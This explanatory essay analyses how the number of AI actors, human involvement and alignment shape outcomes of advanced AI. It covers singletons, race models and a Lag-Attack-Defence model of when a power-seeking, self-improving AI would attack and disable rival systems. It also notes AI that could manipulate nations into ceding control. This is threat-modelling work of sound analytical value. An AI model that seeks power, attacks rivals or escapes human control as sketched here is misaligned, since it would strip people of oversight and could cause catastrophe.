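# How the number of actors and human involvement shape outcomes of advanced AI

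## The four variables: capability, number of actors, human involvement and alignment

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring broad prosperity, but it could also bring dictatorship, war, a slow loss of human influence or human extinction. The outcome depends partly on how capable AI systems become, but governments could use the same system for different ends, such as helping to cure diseases or running a secret police. The outcome therefore also depends on how many actors hold the capability, how far people still take part in decisions, and whose goals the systems serve. An actor is any person, firm, state or autonomous AI system that can decide how to use the most capable AI. A controller is the human or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows.

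These variables can vary independently. For example, a very capable system may need human approval for every step, while a mediocre one may run unattended for months.

### Capability

Three levels of capability are enough for most arguments about how AI affects society. At the lowest level, a person plans the work and uses AI as a tool to speed up parts of it, such as searching, drafting or completing lines of code. At the middle level, systems match human experts across most work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale by Morris and colleagues on which an "Expert" system performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. At the highest level, superintelligence far exceeds even groups of experts working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands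 of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, with later tools, they might build a superintelligence first and have it do the work.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) fits none of these levels well. Genewein and colleagues use it for roughly the median human level, whereas *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform nearly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. That essay also includes guaranteed control in its definition of tool AI, which mixes what a system can do with who is in charge of it.

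Real systems reach higher levels on some tasks than on others. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI. They report that by 2026, AI had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. It had also moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

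A system can be dangerous without reaching the top level of capability. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) use the word "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could stop even if everyone agreed to try. They suggest several abilities that might be enough. One is outdoing the world's top scientists and engineers combined, which looks like superintelligence. But a less intelligent system might also be prepotent, just as a virus can kill an organism far more intelligent than itself. It might copy itself and consume resources faster than people could respond, or manipulate nations into giving up control.

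### Controllers and AI systems

The question "How many AIs will there be?" is ambiguous because "AIs" could mean the systems or the actors who control them. A company that runs a million copies of a program is one controller, and a hundred governments might share a single system.

It can be hard to say how many AI systems or human controllers there are. Critch and Krueger count AI systems as separate when they run on separate hardware or virtual machines, with dense communication within each unit and little between units. They count an institution as one controller when it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it like a single person. They leave open when real institutions meet that condition. A disciplined company probably does, but a coalition government in a crisis may not.

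Crossing the two counts gives four cases of what Critch and Krueger call delegation, in which humans hand a task to AI:

- **One human, one AI.** A person asks one agent to research a topic and write it up. Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with this case.
- **One human, many AIs.** A company runs a fleet of systems. They all work for the same owner, yet machines that each do their own job may together produce too much waste or use too much energy. Switching them off is harder too. One doctor can safely take a sick day, but a hospital cannot have all its doctors do so at once.
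- **Many humans, one AI.** Several institutions jointly oversee a system that distributes electricity. They have to settle what it should do when they disagree, and also whether any one of them may shut it down or whether all must consent.
- **Many humans, many AIs.** Two self-driving cars meet, each carrying its own passenger. Each car has to protect its passenger and respect the other vehicle, and the manufacturers have to keep thousands of such encounters from adding up to a traffic jam.

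The last case has already gone wrong in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in stock market history.

Critch and Krueger argue that a world with one human and one powerful AI will not stay that way for long. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use their invention. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups will try to reproduce what they have seen. This argument is based on incentives, and its timing is vague. Falling costs should also increase the number of actors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years if the trend held. But the first actor might be able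 to use those six years to prevent anyone else from catching up. How often this is a realistic concern depends on the gaps between developers.

The number of actors can also exceed the number of controllers. As long as AI systems follow instructions, the controllers are the actors. But a system that pursues its own course and that nobody can overrule is also an actor, so a world with one controller may have two or more actors.

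### Human involvement

Engineers have graded human involvement for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that a user of present AI agents can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates all five with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keeps the agent's abilities constant.

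In the original scale, the role with the least human involvement is the observer, who still has an emergency off-switch. A society can have even less involvement, so the table adds two grades below the observer and merges some of the upper ones.

| Grade | What people do | The economic report |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | Plan the work and make the choices | The user picks sources and datasets; the agent summarises them on request |
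| People approve | Consent at set points to what the system proposes | The agent picks the datasets, but asks before it settles the format |
| People can stop | Watch, and hold an off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report; the user could only have shut it down |
| People are informed | Learn of decisions they cannot halt | The report goes out, and the user reads it afterwards |
| People are absent | Nothing | Other AI agents order the report, read it and act on it |

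Developers can choose the grade of human involvement, at least in principle. Feng and colleagues stress that a developer can build a highly capable agent that consults its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from a large enterprise, rates what an agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. The capability rating informs the permission but does not determine it. Competition may limit the developer's choice, since a firm whose rivals have dropped their approval steps may feel unable to keep its own. Many such decisions could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

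The grades are less clear-cut than they look, for two reasons. First, Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be an AI, so an agent can ask permission at every step without any human taking part. Second, an off-switch is useful only if people can bear the consequences of using it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes a network of interdependent AI agents that, like the internet or the power grid, nobody can shut down because too much human activity relies on it. Even if people in that world had every off-switch, they might still belong in the "informed" row in practice.

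### Aligned with whom

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. This definition is incomplete unless it specifies which people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on his social network. The system does this, but it also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark leaves it running after he finds out. The system is aligned with Mark but misaligned with society. Making it better at following Mark's wishes would not fix this, because it already follows them.

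Korinek and Balwit call agreement with the operator's goals "direct alignment" and agreement with the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects, "social alignment". For questions of power, three kinds of system are worth distinguishing:

- **Obedient AI** reliably does what its controller intends, whatever that is. Mark's recommender is a modest example.
- **Broadly aligned AI** serves people at large and refuses to serve a controller against them.
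- **Misaligned AI** pursues goals that neither its controller nor people at large want. Korinek and Balwit's small-scale case is Ted, who wants an unbiased system for screening job applicants and removes race from the data. The system picks up on names, addresses and schools instead, and reproduces the bias he was trying to avoid.

At least one developer is trying to build broadly aligned AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its AI model Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the document, quotes a passage under which Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised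 models do not fully fit it, so a single company may well have systems in more than one alignment category.

A narrower proposal is that AI agents should obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the version by O'Keefe and colleagues, in which an agent refuses illegal actions even when they would serve its principal, the person it works for. This would prevent many abuses, but presumably not abuses by someone who both controls the AI and writes the laws.

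The weakness of broad alignment is that "people at large" do not agree. Korinek and Balwit concede that ideal social alignment cannot be achieved and that society can at best rank some outcomes above others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists an assistant that favours society at the expense of its user as a possible failure, so refusing the controller is not always right either. Critch and Krueger avoid the disagreement by focusing on the worst outcomes, since people who cannot agree on what an aligned AI would do can mostly agree that it should not make the world unsurvivable.

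### One-actor and many-actor worlds

A world with one actor is usually called a singleton, a term from Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could contain a great variety of independent groups, as a liberal state does.

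The idea attracts Bostrom because a singleton can solve coordination problems, especially arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that a bad singleton could ruin a whole civilisation. Today, a state that adopts a disastrous economic system falls behind its competitors. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and neighbours may invade. Under a singleton, there are no outside powers to create these pressures. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. This would be a case of lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes practically permanent. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

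The opposite is a multipolar scenario, which the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. This definition covers anything from two rival superpowers to ten thousand firms. Takahashi divides these worlds by what prevents a singleton. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or rivalry prevent it. A world that depends on a treaty in this way could end when the treaty does. In his "ecosystem" scenario, AI stops improving before anyone can dominate, and many interdependent systems remain.

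Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* combines these scenarios with Aristotle's two questions about governments: how many rule, and for whose benefit. In Inoue's scheme, a single ruler is a philosopher king if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. But a superintelligence that is perfectly aligned with a tyrant also produces a tyranny. Mark's recommender shows the same problem at a smaller scale.

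The front-runner's lead and decisive strategic advantage help explain which kind of world arises. A lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of the next actor. It becomes a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Takahashi's stricter test requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The advantage is always relative to the opposition. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough now. An actor without this advantage can still do catastrophic harm, for instance by starting a war that destroys both sides.

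The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by the investment each side needs to win, while *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other interpretations, including the extent of the damage and the stability of the whole system. AI does not clearly favour either side, because a program that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the result depends in part on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. The balance affects how the number of actors shapes outcomes. Each additional actor is another possible attacker when attack is easy, but a small actor can hold out against a large one if defence is easier.

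### Outcomes

Four outcomes matter for any combination of these variables: whether humanity survives, who holds power, how well people live, and whether anyone can correct mistakes. A good result on one does not ensure a good result on the others. People could live comfortably under a singleton they cannot remove, and a world of many free and similarly powerful states could be destroyed in a war. Even the ability to correct mistakes guarantees little by itself. Critch and Krueger allow for the possibility that AI leads to human extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point.

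## What decides whether one actor pulls ahead

A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if its holder can use it before rivals can protect themselves. A three-week lead might be enough if disabling every competing AI project takes a few days, but even three months would be too short if it takes a year. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based their Lag-Attack-Defence model on this comparison. It gives the probability that the first very powerful AI system ends up as the only one.

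### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model deals with autonomous AI systems that seek power and can improve themselves. The first such system has a reason to disable any later one, since a rival could interfere with its plans, and later systems have a reason to prepare for this. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence and fails against one that has. The outcome depends on four lengths of time:

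- Takeoff time (TT) runs from a system's creation until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second system needs, after its takeoff, to plan and set up a defence.

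Suppose the clock starts when the first system's takeoff begins. The first system can attack at TT + AT, and the second can have its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The first system therefore wins alone if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

AT < LT + DT.

So a takeoff that lasts years gives the second system no more protection than one that lasts days. The defender also has to work faster than the attacker by more than the lag.

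Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the shape of the takeoff does matter. He imagined a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. This project becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The disagreement arises because relative capability decides the fight in Bostrom's example, whereas in the simple model a finished defence holds against any attacker, however advanced. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff matters if the odds depend on relative capability.

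Takeoff time also no longer cancels out if the two systems take off at different speeds. If TT1 is the leader's takeoff time and TT2 is the follower's, the condition becomes AT < LT + DT + (TT2 − TT1). A follower that copies the leader's methods and takes off faster therefore makes up some of its lag.

Nobody knows these durations, so the model uses probabilities. The first system always wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which allows a rough estimate. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might give a single winner a probability of at least 0.92. A finer method gives each duration a normal distribution. The table has two cases from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, followed by two illustrative cases, in days, with longer and less certain durations. Each cell gives the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

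| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, fast attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |
| Illustrative, long lag | 90 (20) | 120 (30) | 60 (20) | about 0.77 |
| Illustrative, short lag | 30 (20) | 120 (30) | 60 (20) | about 0.23 |

In the third case, the attacker's margin, LT + DT − AT, has a mean of 90 + 60 − 120 = 30 days. If the durations are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation is √(20² + 20² + 30²), or about 41 days. The mean is then 0.73 standard deviations above zero, and the margin is positive with probability 0.77. Cutting the mean lag to 30 days makes the mean margin −30 days and the probability 0.23. Each day cut from the lag therefore lowers the leader's chances by about 0.9 percentage points on average. A day cut from the defence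 time has the same effect, because the margin depends on the sum of the two.

It is unclear whether attack or defence would be faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides spend little. If each side has only the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, which lets the attacker in. But a defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly every flaw can keep the attacker out.

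### When an attack is worth the risk

A system that could win might still decide not to attack. Let p be its estimate of the chance of success, including the chance that its rival never bothers to defend. If it maximises expected utility, it attacks when

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(no attack).

If, to use invented values, victory is worth 100 to the system, leaving the rival alone 40 and a failed attack 0, the system attacks when its chance of success, p, is above 0.4. That means it attacks in the long-lag illustrative case but not in the short-lag one. If retaliation and lost trade lower the value of failure to −200, the threshold rises to 0.8 and even the system with a 90-day lag doesn't attack. But if failing is no worse than not trying, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such systems to value victory so highly that the leader will almost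 always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less attractive. A system that is behind can win by attacking only if AT + LT < DT, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening with the 90-day lag. A system that thinks it has a 50% chance of being the leader therefore has about a 0.38 chance of success, just below the original threshold of 0.4. It also has no defence while it prepares its attack, so the true leader may destroy it.

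Additional rivals make a single winner less likely, because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it had an independent 0.77 chance against each, its chance of beating them all would be 0.59 with two rivals and 0.27 with five. The chances are not really independent, since an attacker that is fast against one rival will probably be fast against the others. But splitting its resources between several attacks would slow each one down. More rivals also mean more potential attackers, which gives every system a stronger reason to spend time on defence.

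The model does not include bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a leader could accept concessions from its rival and then attack anyway, so the rival has no reason to make them. This seems plausible for two superintelligent machines with no authority over them, but less so for companies, which have courts and contracts, or for states that trade with each other. The model also treats the contest as a single round and a completed defence as permanent, although real attackers can try again. The model is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for forecasting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many actors would probably be safer, and they use the model mainly to look for ways to make attacks less tempting.

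### Whether a lead grows

A 90-day lead matters more if AI improves a great deal in 90 days. The front-runner can use its AI to build better AI, which can then build still better AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the usual reason for expecting a small lead to become an overwhelming one. A lead can grow that much only if the returns to self-improvement are high enough and the process is fast compared with the length of the lead.

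Suppose that capability C grows at a rate proportional to C raised to some power r. If r is exactly 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. A follower that goes through the same process later stays behind by a constant ratio. If r is above 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps growing. If r is below 1, that ratio shrinks towards 1, even though the follower is still the same number of days behind. So self-improvement produces a runaway winner only if returns are increasing (r is above 1) or something stops the follower from running the same process.

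If capability grows exponentially, the leader is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as capable as its rival. With a 90-day lead and capability doubling every 180 days, the leader is 1.4 times as capable, which doesn't look much like dominance. If capability doubles every 30 days, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every 7 days, more than 7,000 times. To be 100 times as capable with the same lead, the leader would have to double its capability about every two weeks. This is difficult if each improvement requires months of training a new model, though improvements to the software around a model can come much faster.

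The leader also has to turn capability into power before the follower catches up. A cyberattack on rival projects might take days or weeks, but winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would probably take longer than a lead of a few months allows.

The most direct evidence on the speed of self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates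 from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

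If the pace has doubled, a three-month lead now contains about as much progress as a six-month lead used to. That is a real advantage, but a doubled pace is far from capability doubling every two weeks. Time horizons give a rough estimate of the actual doubling time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, or double every 3.6 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits METR's data with a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which outsiders cannot run on their own machines, and finds that openly available models are about 4.4 months behind. At that rate, closed models' time horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open models. A runaway requires a doubling time much shorter than the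 lead, but by this measure the doubling time and the lead are about the same length.

The returns to self-improvement are harder to estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Overall progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so doubling it without extra compute requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so this faster algorithmic progress needs four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

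If making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress, experiments are a major bottleneck. But this does not show that r is below 1, because a modest improvement in a model might speed up researchers a lot. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

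One developer would pull ahead only if the others did not accelerate too, and OpenAI seems to be accelerating. Liberty (2026) reports in *Living One Model Ahead* that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Two developers whose progress compounds at similar rates can both leave the rest of the world behind without either defeating the other.

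### How large the current gaps are

Estimates of current leads run from about two months to seven, partly because they compare different things. The best-documented gap is between closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. This gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single measurement can mislead. Raschka also gives gaps at release for older models, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

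The gap in cybersecurity appears larger, which matters because a cyberattack may be the quickest way to disable a rival. The research group Epoch AI measures these skills with a separate index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the two best closed models had reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 is also older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so timing may explain some of the difference between Epoch's figure and Raschka's.

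The leading closed developers are closer to each other. In late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Mozilla cites an Epoch estimate that 8 points correspond to about four months, so Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would equal about two and a half months.

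Which actor is ahead can also depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that when the model first topped the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

All these figures compare released models, but an attacker would use the best model it has. The gap between released and internal models may matter most, and it is the hardest to measure from outside. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had moved some plans forward by six months. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the data include internal models.

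Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. Releasing a model takes safeguards, interfaces, legal work and agreements with cloud providers, which all distract from building the next one. Revenue from selling a model also becomes less important to a company that expects to reach superintelligence first. Safety concerns also widen the gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some staff consider unreleased models too powerful to ever release. And as progress speeds up, the same delay before release means a larger difference in capability.

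In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, with the illustrative attack time of 120 days and defence time of 60 days, Kimi's lag of 93 days again gives the leader a chance of nearly 0.8 against the open-weight runner-up. But the leader also has to beat its closest closed rival, and if that rival is 60 days behind, the leader's chance is only one half. The lags have some basis in data, but the attack and defence times do not, and an attack time of 30 days would make victory nearly certain in both cases. Current leads may therefore be long enough for one actor to win, but only if attacks are fast.

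### Compute, copying and theft

A lead in compute could last longer than a lead in ideas, since a rival can learn a new training method in an afternoon but may wait years for a data centre. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which favours American developers as a group more than any one of them. Our World in Data notes that the seven largest known training runs all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although about half of the notable models in the data, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

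The distribution of computing power may become more unequal. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that these two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He argues in 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* that they will be getting half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation. If he is right, two actors would dominate rather than one.

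Compute can also move from one actor to another. The Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網, in *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), summarises a report in which SemiAnalysis attributes Google's fall to fifth place in the AI race partly to a deal to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips, with no right to take them back. Export controls don't stop every transfer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

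Ideas spread more easily than chips. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. The same Taiwanese article mentions Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the architecture behind current language models, leaving Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper joining Anthropic. Rivals can also study a released product and try to reproduce what it does without access to the code.

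Developers try to slow this down through secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy also leaves rivals less sure how far behind they are, which in the Lag-Attack-Defence model makes them less likely to attack and more likely to work on their defences. Outsiders may also learn of a jump in capability only months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

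Publishing a model's weights shortens everyone's lag at once. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a steady series of such releases since Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, many from Chinese companies. These releases give many people real offensive capability. In an offline test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and with no human input. It failed to do the same with Chrome. Defenders can use the same model, so publication can speed up defence as well as attack. But it does little to close the gap with models that developers don't release.

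A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best internal model would not have to train it, and its lag could drop from months to days. In the illustrative case, cutting the lag from 90 days to 30 would lower the leader's chance of winning alone from 0.77 to 0.23. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model at scale. It would have nearly the same capability as the leader while the stolen model stayed current, but without the leader's researchers and training methods, it might fall behind again when the next model arrived.

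## How the number of developers changes speed and caution

The Lag-Attack-Defence model takes the gap between developers as given, but developers partly choose it. A company that is behind can catch up by testing its AI systems less, and a leader that sees a rival approaching can do the same to stay ahead. If a system then escapes control, the damage falls on everyone, including people who had no part in the race. Most models of this problem imply that developers move faster and less cautiously when there are more of them, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

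### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races builds on, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

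Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

s = μ/(en),

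and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams raise the danger because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by cutting corners. Enmity also raises it. A larger μ lowers it, since skill then decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little.

Knowledge about capabilities makes things worse. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with full enmity (e = 1).

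| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill also matters a lot, five teams can be safer than two, because the best of five is rarely weak. This is the one exception to the rule that more teams bring more danger. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5% when skill matters a lot (μ = 6), but raises it from 56% to 72% when skill matters less (μ = 1).

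### Gan's model of a shared hazard and a private prize

In the 2013 model, teams choose once and the race is over. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race that lasts for months or years and asks how much faster rival developers go than they would under a rule that binds them all. The race covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

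The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. It rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. All developers share this hazard, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all, but only one can win the prize of commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied.

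Gan then works out when a developer would accept a delay. The "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff. A racing developer accepts the month only if this value is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the hurdle. Its symbols are:

- **N** is the number of developers, three in the baseline.
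- **r** is the monthly discount rate, or what a developer loses by collecting its payoff a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- **κ** (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. The baseline value of 0.075 improves the odds by about 8% a month.
- **π** is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, here one half. It has nothing to do with circles.

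For example, if one of three developers arrives a month sooner, it gains 0.25% from the earlier payoff and 2.5% from its better chance of the prize, or 2.75% in total. Its own research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so it counts only a third of the value of a month's delay. It therefore accepts the delay only when the full value is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three slow down together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The developers also count the whole hazard, so a month's delay is worthwhile once its value reaches 0.25%.

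| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

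Outcomes are the same with four developers as with five because both groups use 95% of the compute, the most available after safety research.

The 75% starting point is an assumption, not an estimate. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The model's useful results are comparisons with this starting point, but they also depend on it. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the hurdle for three racing developers falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, so competition distorts their choices less. For comparison, Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk was between 5% and 10%.

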